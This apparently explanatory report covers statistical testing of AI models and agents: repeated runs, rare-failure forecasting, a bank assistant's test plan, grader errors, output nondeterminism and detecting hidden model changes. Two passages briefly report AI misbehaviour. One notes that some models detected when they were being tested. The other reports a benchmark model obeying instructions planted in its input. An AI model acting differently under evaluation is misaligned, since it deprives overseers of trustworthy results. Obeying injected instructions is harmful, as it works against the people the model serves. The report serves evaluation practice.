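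An AI system is easier to improve when it fails consistently on the same tasks. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response by researchers to NIST's draft guidance on testing, contrasts an agent that fails on a fixed set of tasks with one that fails on different tasks each time. An organisation can fix the first agent's known weaknesses or avoid using it for those tasks, but it can't predict where the second will fail.

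Consistency and pass^k are different measures. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent's outcomes as consistent if it always succeeds or always fails at the same task. An agent that fails on every run is perfectly consistent under that definition, but its pass^k is zero.

### NIST's guidance from 2026

NIST issued two documents on statistical testing in early 2026. It announced the first, a draft of AI 800-2, on 30 January in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and took comments until 31 March. The draft sets out voluntary practices for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside testing firms. It covers automated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that software grades.

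According to the Princeton researchers, the draft distinguishes the same two sources of variation as Miller and treats the number of runs per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement, and they used five runs per task in their own work. They are promoting their own framework, but their argument is sound, because a team that runs each question once cannot estimate W and so can't know whether it needed more runs.

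*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the draft. Ten governments' institutes and partners produced it in July. The network recommends running each question several times but sets no minimum. It also recommends documenting the number of runs and reporting standard errors or confidence intervals with every result. It advises testers to choose statistics that match their purpose, such as average accuracy for typical use and worst-case figures for risk assessment.

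The second NIST document, AI 800-3, followed in February. In its announcement, NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the exact questions in the test) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider population of similar questions). The two need different margins of error. In the 100-question example, a team interested only in those 100 questions can leave out B, because it isn't treating them as a sample of a wider population. Its standard error would be 0.028 with one run and 0.010 with eight. A team that wants to predict how the model will do on next month's questions has to keep B and report 0.030 with one run or 0.014 with eight.

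NIST also demonstrates a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and separates B from W, using results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on both of two sets of reasoning problems, one about simple tables of data and one about logical validity. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run, while the logic questions varied less in difficulty. The method can give narrower margins of error than simple averaging, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, which the team has to check.

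### Failures too rare to appear in a test

Standard errors are not much use when a test finds no failures, because the formula then gives an error of zero. A team can instead calculate how high the failure rate could be without the test revealing it. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in N runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 1% and N at 300, that chance is 4.9%. A team that sees no failures in 300 runs can therefore say with about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, but it cannot rule out a rate just below 1%, which would mean almost 10,000 failures in a million uses.

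If a system completes a set of runs without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is, as a rule of thumb, 3 divided by the number of runs. It takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 runs, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to learn more from a smaller test. Queries that have never caused a failure can still differ in how likely they are to cause one. One might have a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing the unwanted output, and another a 1-in-a-billion chance. They call this chance the elicitation probability and estimate it for every query in the test, either from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens or by sampling many outputs.

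They then look only at the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that the riskiest queries roughly follow the pattern

−ln Q(n) = C / nᶜ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the constants C and c come from fitting a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1% chance. The values of −ln Q are 6.9 and 4.6, so each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the value by two thirds. Continuing the pattern gives a 4.6% chance for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. The developer could then look for queries of that kind before launch.

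Risk can also build up even when no single query is dangerous. If 100,000 customers each send a message with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models that are now old. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, the share was 72% and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third of forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

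A forecast within a factor of ten is useful as a warning. It cannot show that a system meets a 1% limit, because the true rate could then be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%. The method also has limits that Jones and colleagues acknowledge:

- They never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, so a forecast for billions of uses relies on the pattern continuing.
- They assume that future queries resemble the test queries. An attacker who adapts to the model would break that assumption, and so would customers who start using the system for something new.
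- The forecast depends on ten data points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different answer.

Cost is another obstacle for a hosted model that hides its token probabilities. In their more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries, or at least a million outputs in total.

### A tolerance for the complaints assistant

To make its limit of 99 correct runs in 100 testable for complaints about housing, food or heating, the bank has to say what it will run, how often, and when it will stop. It could write:

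1. Any label other than "escalate" counts as a failure, including an invalid label or no answer. Differences in the wording of the explanation do not count.
2. A senior handler chooses ten complaints that clearly fall under the rule. Staff run each one 800 times with the model, settings and instructions that customers will get.
3. The assistant passes if it fails no more than three times on each complaint.
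4. Staff stop testing a complaint at the fourth failure, or after 800 runs.
5. After a failed test, nobody may repeat it until the bank has changed the assistant. The bank then runs the whole test again and keeps the record of the failed one.
6. For the first month of use, staff also read every complaint that the assistant marks "routine". If they find a second one that it should have escalated, the bank switches the assistant off and staff label all complaints themselves.

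Allowing up to three failures in 800 runs per complaint limits the risk of both passing a bad assistant and rejecting a good one. An assistant that fails on a complaint in 1% of runs has only a 4% chance of passing the test for that complaint. One that fails in 0.1% of runs on each of the ten complaints, ten times better than the bank requires, has about a 91% chance of passing all ten tests. A simpler rule of 300 runs per complaint with no failures would give about the same protection against a bad assistant, but the good one would have only a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 runs without a failure.

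A bad assistant usually fails testing early. At temperature 1, the assistant failed to escalate the rent complaint in 33% of runs, so staff would reach the fourth failure after about 12 runs.

The fifth rule prevents the bank from repeating the test until the assistant passes by chance. An assistant that fails on a complaint in 1% of runs has a 4% chance of passing the test on a single attempt, but about a one in three chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. For the same reason, the International Network considers it best practice to write down, review and approve the plan before the test begins.

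The sixth rule concerns live use. If the bank receives 200 such complaints in the first month, an assistant that misses 0.1% of them would trigger the rule by bad luck about 2% of the time. An assistant that misses 1% would trigger it 59% of the time, and one that misses 3% would almost always trigger it.

Testing ten complaints gives little evidence about the others. The bank could also draw 800 different complaints at random from those that fall under the rule, run each one once, and again allow three failures. That would test the average failure rate across all such complaints, so an assistant could pass while failing every time on one unusual complaint.

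The bank cannot determine from statistics whether 1% is the right limit. If 2,000 customers a year write that they cannot pay for housing, food or heating, a 1% failure rate leaves 20 of them waiting in the ordinary queue. Someone at the bank has to decide whether that is acceptable, ideally after measuring how many such complaints staff miss without the assistant.

### What the runs cost

The bank's ten-complaint test takes 8,000 runs. At two cents each, that is $160, which is trivial for a bank. An agent that spends an hour on each task might cost $5 a run, so the same test would cost $40,000. The bank would also have to repeat the test whenever it changed its instructions or the provider changed the model.

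Grading a model's answers to a benchmark can take more work than running it. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) notes that grading a large benchmark can take hundreds of hours of human work. Its method uses fewer questions by estimating each question's difficulty from earlier models' answers, then giving a new model the questions that reveal most about its ability. This is efficient for ranking models but less suitable for risk management, because a test that skips questions the model will probably get right can also skip one it would unexpectedly get wrong.

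Repeated runs may not be the best use of a fixed budget either. In the 100-question example, 800 runs spread over 100 questions gave a standard error of 0.014, but one run on each of 800 questions would give 0.011. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from other researchers. In one model by Žatuchin, increasing the number of repeats from one to 20 raised a measure of reliability only from 0.347 to 0.365. Wang and co-authors had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers, and found that changing the order of the answers led to 62.5% agreement with human verdicts, against 60.9% for extra repeats at the same cost.

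New questions are therefore better for estimating an average, if the organisation has them and knows the correct answers. The bank would have to pay a senior handler to label each extra complaint, whereas rerunning an existing one costs two cents. Repeated runs are also the only way to check a limit that applies to each complaint separately.

### Test questions and real use

Test questions are rarely a random sample of the questions the system will receive, though every calculation so far assumes they are. Teams often write the questions themselves, take them from a public benchmark or reuse last year's records. If energy prices doubled, for example, the bank's 800 past complaints would not represent next winter's. Rao and colleagues note that testing before launch mostly takes place in controlled settings that cannot account for real-world conditions, and that some models have detected when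 they were being tested. A confidence interval doesn't include the error from either problem.

Related questions cause a subtler error. Suppose the bank writes ten versions of each of 30 complaints and gets no failures in 300 runs. If the assistant tends to treat all versions of a complaint alike, the bank has much less evidence than 300 independent complaints would provide. Didenko and colleagues give a standard correction from survey research, known as the design effect:

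1 + ρ(m − 1)

where m is the number of questions in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With m at 10 and ρ at 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 300 runs are worth about 55 independent ones. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to roughly 5%.

This correction can be large. When Miller applied a similar one to a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

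If the bank deliberately tests only the hardest complaints, the test will overstate the failure rate in ordinary use. This is acceptable for finding weaknesses but misleading if the bank reports the result as an average. The bank should therefore keep its random sample and its difficult cases separate.

### Graders that also make mistakes

A simple program can check whether the assistant wrote "escalate", but not whether its explanation promises the customer a refund that the bank has not approved. Teams often use a second language model for that kind of judgement, and the second model's verdicts may vary too.

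Small grading errors can make a system appear to exceed a strict tolerance that it actually meets. Suppose the limit for explanations containing an unapproved promise is 1%, and the assistant's true rate is 0.5%. If the grader catches 90% of these explanations but also wrongly flags 2% of the others, it will flag about 2.4% of all explanations. The bank can correct the estimate if it knows the grader's two error rates, which it has to measure by having people grade a sample of the same outputs.

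The International Network recommends comparing model graders' scores with human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders and checking how often they agree. It also advises testers to consider grading by a fixed rule before choosing a grader whose scores can vary. Agreement between model graders is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models can share weaknesses.

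Answer keys contain errors as well. The Princeton University researchers found wrong answers in the key for τ-bench, a test of customer service agents, so agents that were correct and confident were penalised. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, almost every agent's measured ability to predict its own failures improved. A team with a strict limit should therefore read the failures before it acts on them. It should also read some of the passes, because any errors the grader missed will be among them.

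### Averages and severe failures

Most test scores count every failure equally. If the assistant sends a dispute about a late statement to the wrong queue, the customer is annoyed, but a customer who faces eviction on Friday may lose her home because of the same mistake. An assistant that makes the second kind of mistake 0.5% of the time could have a better overall score than one that makes the first kind 3% of the time.

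This is the Princeton University researchers' main objection to reporting only averages and standard errors. When they read full records of agents' work on τ-bench, they found the most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds, which final accuracy scores did not show. They recommend reporting the distribution of severity and the worst outcomes alongside the average.

An organisation can set separate tolerances for different kinds of case. The bank might accept 5% errors on complaints about late statements, 1% on complaints about housing, food or heating, and no errors in its tests on complaints that mention a threat to life. The strictest category will usually have the fewest past examples, so the bank would have to write its own test cases and could not treat them as a random sample.

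Worst-case figures need care too, because the worst result in a large test is partly bad luck. Suppose the bank runs 300 complaints ten times each, and the assistant has a 5% failure rate on every complaint. About three or four complaints would still fail at least three times in ten by chance. Rerunning only those complaints would show whether the assistant really has trouble with them.

For the most serious failures, the bank may not be able to run enough tests. If it decided that the assistant could miss no more than one threat to life in a million, it would need about three million runs without a miss, on a realistic mix of messages, to show that the assistant met this limit. It would do better to send any message that might contain such a threat straight to a person, and then measure how often that arrangement misses one.

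## How much outputs vary when nothing has been changed

The number of runs a test needs depends on how much the output varies when the prompt, settings and named model stay the same. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) reports an early systematic test of this variation. Each of five models answered eight sets of multiple-choice questions ten times, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed.

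When GPT-4o answered each professional accounting question ten times, all ten replies were identical, character for character, on 4.6% of the questions, and all ten chose the same option on 66.7%. On puzzles about whether a set of directions leads back to the start, the figures were 46% and 99.6%.

GPT-4o gave more than one answer to a third of the accounting questions, at settings that many users expect to be deterministic. Its median accuracy on the full set of accounting questions was 74.5%, but it answered only 57.8% of them correctly in all ten runs. Across all the models and tasks, a model's score on the same questions differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs.

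The models in that test are now old, and all of them ran on servers the researchers did not control. In a separate check, Atil and colleagues ran the smallest one, Llama-3-8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, and its output was deterministic.

### Wording, answer and action

Two runs can differ in wording, in the final answer or in the action that follows. The bank's assistant might label a complaint "escalate" both times but explain the label in different words. It might label the complaint "escalate" in one run and "routine" in the other. If it can also send emails and move complaints between queues, it might give the right label in both runs but move the complaint in only one.

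A risk manager mainly needs to know how often the system's action varies or, if it only advises, how often its answer varies. Wording matters when a customer may rely on it, for example if one version of the explanation promises a refund, or when another program may have to read it. Atil and colleagues warn that a format change that a person would hardly notice can disrupt such a program.

Published figures also depend on how researchers measure agreement. Suppose an assistant has a probability p of escalating a complaint. Two runs agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and ten runs all agree with probability p¹⁰ + (1 − p)¹⁰. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* uses a third measure, outcome consistency, which is (2p − 1)². It equals 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if both outcomes are equally likely.

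| Chance of escalating (p) | Two runs agree | All ten runs agree | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 90% | 0.96 |
| 90% | 82% | 35% | 0.64 |
| 67% | 56% | 2% | 0.12 |

One study could report 82% agreement and another 35% for systems that vary equally. The last row is the rent complaint at temperature 1.

### Short answers from a fixed list

Newer tests show that some models answer very consistently when the answer is short. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, ran a general knowledge test ten times at each of three temperatures. They counted a model as consistent on a question if it chose the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs. At temperature 0.3, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was consistent on 79% of questions and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B on 98%. At temperature 1, the figures were 50% and 94%.

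The models had to give the letter of their choice first, and the researchers usually stopped them after three tokens. The results therefore show how consistently the models choose when they don't reason first.

Reply length may help explain a large gap between two studies' results for Mixtral 8x7B. In the test by Pinhanez and colleagues, the model was consistent on 99% of questions at temperature 0.3. In the test by Atil and colleagues, it gave the same choice in all ten runs on only 23.4% of the accounting questions, even at temperature zero. Atil and colleagues extracted each choice from a longer reply, and they found that agreement fell as replies got longer. The two studies also differed in their questions, servers and definitions of agreement.

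Models of similar age can differ widely in how consistently they perform the same task. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026), researchers gave three models profiles of people and asked them to predict how each person would answer two survey questions about vaccines. They ran each profile ten times at temperature 0.2 and measured agreement across the runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.97 and 0.98 on both questions, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one and 0.77 on the other. A bank that switches models therefore cannot assume that the new one will be as consistent as the old one.

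Verdicts on more complex material vary more, even from recent models. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports on two pipelines that find and repair vulnerabilities in AI-written code. The researchers ran 26 prompts ten times through each pipeline with four Claude models, including Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. On average, 81% of runs reached the most common verdict for the prompt. Depending on the model and pipeline, only 4 to 11 of the 26 prompts got the same verdict every time. On the remaining prompts, the most common verdict appeared in about 72% of runs, so these verdicts varied about as much as those on the rent complaint.

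### Steady totals, changing answers

Other studies found little variation between repeated runs. Cunha and Macedo (2025), in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, asked GPT-5 to write 258 small test cases for checking software specifications, and repeated the task three times. Each time, between 246 and 251 of the cases (95% to 97%) were valid. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), each model's total score varied by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points across five runs, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

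This is good evidence that one run can be enough to estimate an average or to rank models whose scores are not close, but much weaker evidence that individual outputs were stable. GPT-5 produced the same number of valid test cases each time for 33 of the 43 requirements, but Cunha and Macedo note that the cases themselves may have differed. In the study by Pinhanez and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's total score at temperature 0.7 had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, although the model was consistent on just 62% of questions.

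Totals stay steady because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose that 110 of the bank's 1,000 old complaints always get "escalate", 490 always get "routine", and the other 400 get either label with equal probability. The share marked "escalate" would average 31%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point, yet any two runs would label about 200 complaints differently. A manager who saw only the totals, 31% in one run and 30% in the next, could not tell that so many labels had changed.

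Rates based on fewer cases vary more between runs. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) ran two small open models through the same negotiation scenarios with three different seeds. Qwen3.5-9B's overall success rate was 30%, 30% and 29%, but the rate at which it obeyed instructions planted in its input, based on fewer cases, was 57%, 46% and 47%. The failures that concern a risk manager usually make up a small part of a test, so their measured rate can change by ten points while the overall success rate barely changes.

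Some errors recur so consistently that one run is enough to reveal them. One requirement given to GPT-5 was that a professor cannot teach colleagues, meaning other professors who teach the same course. GPT-5 took "colleagues" to mean any other professor, so it got wrong all nine cases meant to break the rule, three in each run. A person could have found the misunderstanding by reading the first set, and the later runs revealed nothing new.

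### Lists, themes and summaries

Variation is much greater when the model decides for itself what to include. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, studied a task close to the bank's. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same 1,000 customer feedback records and asked it ten times for the main reasons for the feedback, the main problems and the main feature requests. They first matched themes with similar names, so that a change of wording alone would not count as a difference. For two runs that list K₁ and K₂ themes, of which M match, they define theme churn as

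1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

A churn of 0 means all the themes match, and 1 means none do. Opus 4.8 averaged 0.765, so two lists of five themes would have only about one in common. A monthly report produced this way could show a new set of "top problems" even if customers' complaints had not changed.

Bagal and colleagues also tested an agent that used a stored list of themes, with the records already assigned to them. Its churn was 0.104, and whenever a theme appeared in two runs, it had the same number of records in both. The stored themes explain much of this improvement, because the agent didn't have to sort the records again in each run. The experiment does not show whether the themes were right, or whether rebuilding the list would produce the same ones.

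Public chatbots show similar variation in recommendations and other lists. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 prompts to the web versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity in July 2026. They sent each chatbot every prompt 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, producing 60,000 answers. Two answers to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time. On average, 60% of the items in either list appeared in both.

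The text was almost never identical across runs. The whole list stayed the same across all 50 runs in about 5% of combinations of prompt, service and country, and the first item stayed the same in 26%. The services therefore look more consistent when "the same answer" is defined more loosely.

This experiment was less controlled than the others because the services chose the model and searched the web. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences in the model label had no consistent effect and that answers collected further apart in time were no less alike. Search results explained only part of the variation. When two ChatGPT answers used the same search query and cited the same sites, their lists still scored 0.82 for agreement in order, where 1 means identical.

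### Agents that take actions

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* reports the broadest repeated test of agents. It ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task, at temperature zero where that setting was available. The tasks were 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 airline customer service tasks from τ-bench. An agent succeeds in τ-bench only if the final database matches the intended one, so the test measures what the agent did to the booking rather than what it told the customer.

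Readers should use only the corrected figures. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains that the formula in the February 2026 preprint gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs succeeded or all five failed. Under the corrected formula, a task scores 0.36 if the agent succeeds in four of the five runs and 0.04 if it succeeds in three.

Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model completed 79.5% of the airline tasks and had an outcome consistency of 0.829. With five runs per task, the chance that two runs of the same task disagree, one succeeding and the other failing, is 5/8 of the gap between the consistency score and 1, or about 11%. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the older GPT-5.2 completed 60.3% of the tasks and had a consistency of 0.795, which gives about 13%. Accuracy rose by 19 percentage points between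 the two models, while disagreement fell by only about two, and with just 26 tasks that fall could be due to chance.

Results on GAIA's more open-ended tasks varied more widely. The agents listed on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA scored between 0.58 and 0.84 for consistency, which means that two runs of the same task had different outcomes 10% to 26% of the time. The least accurate agent, which answered 12.9% of questions correctly, scored 0.84 because it failed so regularly. Three agents with accuracies between 68.5% and 79.2% had the same score.

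Under outcome consistency, any two failures also count as agreement. If an airline agent refunds too much on one run and cancels the wrong booking on the next, the two outcomes count as matching. A risk manager would want to know about both errors, so the bank should record which action the agent took as well as whether it was correct.

Agents varied more in the order of their actions than in the kinds of action they chose. On GAIA, similarity scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.90 for the mix of actions and from 0.53 to 0.79 for their order. The order in which an agent reads two web pages before answering a question is unimportant, but opening a customer's account before checking the customer's identity breaks a rule even when the final result is correct.

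Resource use also varied. GAIA's resource scores, which combine measures such as time, expense and number of calls, ranged from 0.54 to 0.77, corresponding to standard deviations of very roughly 60% and 25% of the average, respectively. An organisation that bases its budget on one run could set it much too high or too low.

The researchers tested only one agent design per benchmark, and the newest model they tested came out in May 2026, before GPT-6. They also point out that temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the higher temperatures some tasks need.

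### Why long answers and multi-step tasks vary more

Each token affects the ones after it, so two runs have more chances to diverge in a longer answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that numerical differences shifted token probabilities by similar amounts in all four models it tested, on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. It concludes that some models' answers vary more than others' probably because of how long the answers are and how often the next token is nearly certain.

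Differences in an agent's text can also change the information it receives. If it searches for "rent arrears policy" on one run and "missed rent" on another, it may retrieve different documents, and even an exactly repeatable model could then reach a different conclusion. If each step has a 2% chance of making two runs diverge, runs of 20 steps will diverge about 33% of the time.

Many of these differences are harmless because there is often more than one way to reach the right result. An agent may correct an early mistake when it gets an error message, but it cannot correct a payment or an email that has already gone out.

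Output length and model size are imperfect predictors of how much outputs vary. Reasoning models write more before they answer, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found them generally more reliable than other models, though not significantly more consistent on the airline tasks. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a problem. However, Pinhanez and colleagues found that larger models were far more consistent on multiple-choice questions, where there was no solution route to vary.

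### When one run is enough

One run per case gives a useful estimate of average performance when the model picks from a short list and the test has hundreds of cases. In the newer studies of such tests, total scores varied between runs by about two percentage points or less. A single run cannot reliably rank two models whose scores differ by less than that. It is also a poor basis for judging an individual case, a rare failure, an open-ended summary or an agent that can take actions.

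The bank can check how much repeated runs would help by running its whole test set twice and counting the labels that change. Half the share of labels that change estimates W, the average within-question variance. If 20 of 1,000 complaints change label, W is about 0.01, and further runs would make the average only slightly more precise. If 200 change, W is about 0.10, and further runs would help considerably more.

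Two runs are too few to reliably identify the complaints whose labels vary between runs. If the assistant gives a complaint the wrong label in 10% of runs, two runs will differ only 18% of the time, and even ten runs will all agree 35% of the time.

The bank also can't identify those complaints by subject. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues found that differences between individual prompts accounted for about two thirds of the variation in stability, while topic, service and country together accounted for less than 5%. Prompts the researchers wrote themselves produced more stable outputs than those from existing collections, so the bank should test real complaints as well as ones its staff invent.

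The number of runs needed also depends on how close the decision is. In seven out of ten combinations in the chatbot study, one item came first far more often than any other, and eight runs almost always identified it. When the two leading items were within ten percentage points of each other, eight runs found the more frequent one only about half the time, and 25 runs only about 60% of the time. When a complaint's two leading labels are that close, the bank would do better to record how often each label appears, or send the complaint to a person, than to keep running the assistant to find the most frequent one.

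## Whether a deployer can tell that a supplied model has changed

The bank sees the labels its assistant gives and the name of the model it called, but not the system that produced the labels. If the assistant starts escalating more complaints, the bank has to work out, without inspecting that system, whether version drift is the cause.

### What can change behind a name

In conventional software, a version number or a hash (a code computed from a file's contents) tells an auditor exactly which program a test covered. The name of a hosted model works differently, as Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, point out. It directs each request to a configuration that the provider assembles when the request arrives. Any part of that configuration can change while the name stays the same:

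- The weights, which the provider can alter by training the model further.
- Hidden instructions, which the provider adds ahead of the customer's own text.
- Safety filters, which block or redirect some requests.
- Numerical precision. Storing the weights with fewer digits, known as quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers.
- Routing, which determines the server, or even the model, that handles a request.
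- The serving software and the chips it runs on.

In 2025, changes to hidden instructions caused three incidents with the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

Ristea and Mavroudis define the stability of a name using r(i, c), the configuration that the name i leads to in circumstances c, such as a date, region or type of account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if r(i, c) is the same for every c in C. A name can therefore be unstable on a single day if customers in different regions get different configurations under it.

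The bank can rely on its baseline only while the model's name is stable in this sense.

### What version names and notices reveal

Anthropic and OpenAI both offer model names that each refer to one fixed version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights behind a model name never change, and an updated version gets a new name. Since the 4.6 generation, Anthropic's model names have not included a date, so "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed version even though it looks like a pointer to the latest one.

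The guarantee does not cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling software. Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Anthropic considers such an update the most likely cause if a previously stable model starts to behave differently.

OpenAI gives fixed model versions names such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". Some of its models also return a system fingerprint, a code for the server configuration. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one prompt from the same account with the same settings, and collected 11,600 fingerprints for each of six model names. The number of different fingerprints ranged from 37, for a dated version from May 2024, to 223. No fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of the responses under any name.

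Two responses picked at random would have had different codes at least 81% of the time, so a bank that raised an alarm whenever the code changed would have raised alarms constantly. This doesn't show that the models' answers changed that often, because OpenAI does not document exactly what the code covers, and some codes may only distinguish one group of servers from another. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and leaves it out of its newer interface.

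Providers are more open about retiring a model than about changing one. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI gave six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on 14 October 2026 that they would shut down on 14 January 2027.

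In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it gave 61 days, ending on 30 November 2026. Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service set their own retirement dates, so customers who use Claude through them have to check separately. In 60 days, the bank would have to choose a replacement, adjust its instructions, repeat its tests and approve the result.

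### An early measurement of drift

*How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. One task was to determine, by step-by-step reasoning, whether a number such as 17,077 was prime. The March version classified most numbers correctly, while the June version classified most primes as composite. The average answer length also fell from 638.3 characters to 3.9.

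Critics objected that this test measured a change in how the model responded rather than a loss of ability. The June version had largely stopped writing out its working and usually gave the same answer whatever the number. A model that always answers "composite" scores zero on a list of primes, 50% on an even mix and 100% on a list of composites, so its score depends only on the proportion of composites in the list.

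The objection is sound, but a change in a model's usual behaviour can still harm a deployer. If the assistant began marking nearly every complaint "routine", the bank would have to act even if a different prompt could still produce the right label. Chauvin and colleagues also note that the two versions were openly different, so the comparison did not show a model changing while its name stayed the same.

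### Detecting a change from outside

The most familiar method is to send fixed test prompts on a schedule and compare the scores. Frequent checks can be expensive. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the answers themselves. The tester collects one sample from the original system and another from the system in doubt, using the same prompts. If k measures how similar two answers are, the distance between the samples is

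D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are answers from the original, y and y′ are answers from the other system, and E is the average over pairs of answers to the same prompt. The most effective version of k counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

Suppose two old answers match at 60% of positions on average, and so do two new answers, but an old answer and a new one match at only 48%. D is then 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.48 = 0.24. If nothing had changed, D would be close to zero. To check whether 0.24 could be due to chance, the tester shuffles the answers between the two samples many times and counts how often D is at least 0.24.

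With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking (hidden patterns that mark text as machine-written). It would therefore detect a typical change of this kind about three times in four. It was much less likely to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each endpoint was one company's service for one model, and each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all its endpoints passed. Gao and colleagues disclose this connection and state that no provider saw the results before publication.

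A detected difference does not necessarily mean that quality has declined. On a coding test, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in the difference in their accuracy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the detection test to unofficial resellers of well-known models, warns that a pass covers only the samples evaluated and does not certify that a provider is serving the model it claims.

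The bank has no published weights to check the hosted model against, so it has to compare the model's current answers with earlier ones. It must collect those earlier answers on the day it approves the assistant, because it may not be able to get them later.

#### Cheaper methods

Token probabilities contain more information than the chosen token. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. They repeat this several times, average the values for each token and compare the averages from two periods. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training.

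They compared it with two alternatives on 290 altered versions of five small models. The detection score in the table is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Detection score | Yearly cost of hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
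| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |

The designers of log probability tracking also built this benchmark, and they filled it with small changes, which favour a very sensitive method.

They then checked 189 live endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 were to models with openly available weights, and none were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly. Most of the 37 changes therefore remain unconfirmed.

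Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* describes their method for detecting model changes without them. The method sends prompts at temperature zero, choosing ones for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely output. These near-ties make the method very sensitive to changes in the model, though they are a problem for anyone who needs repeatable output.

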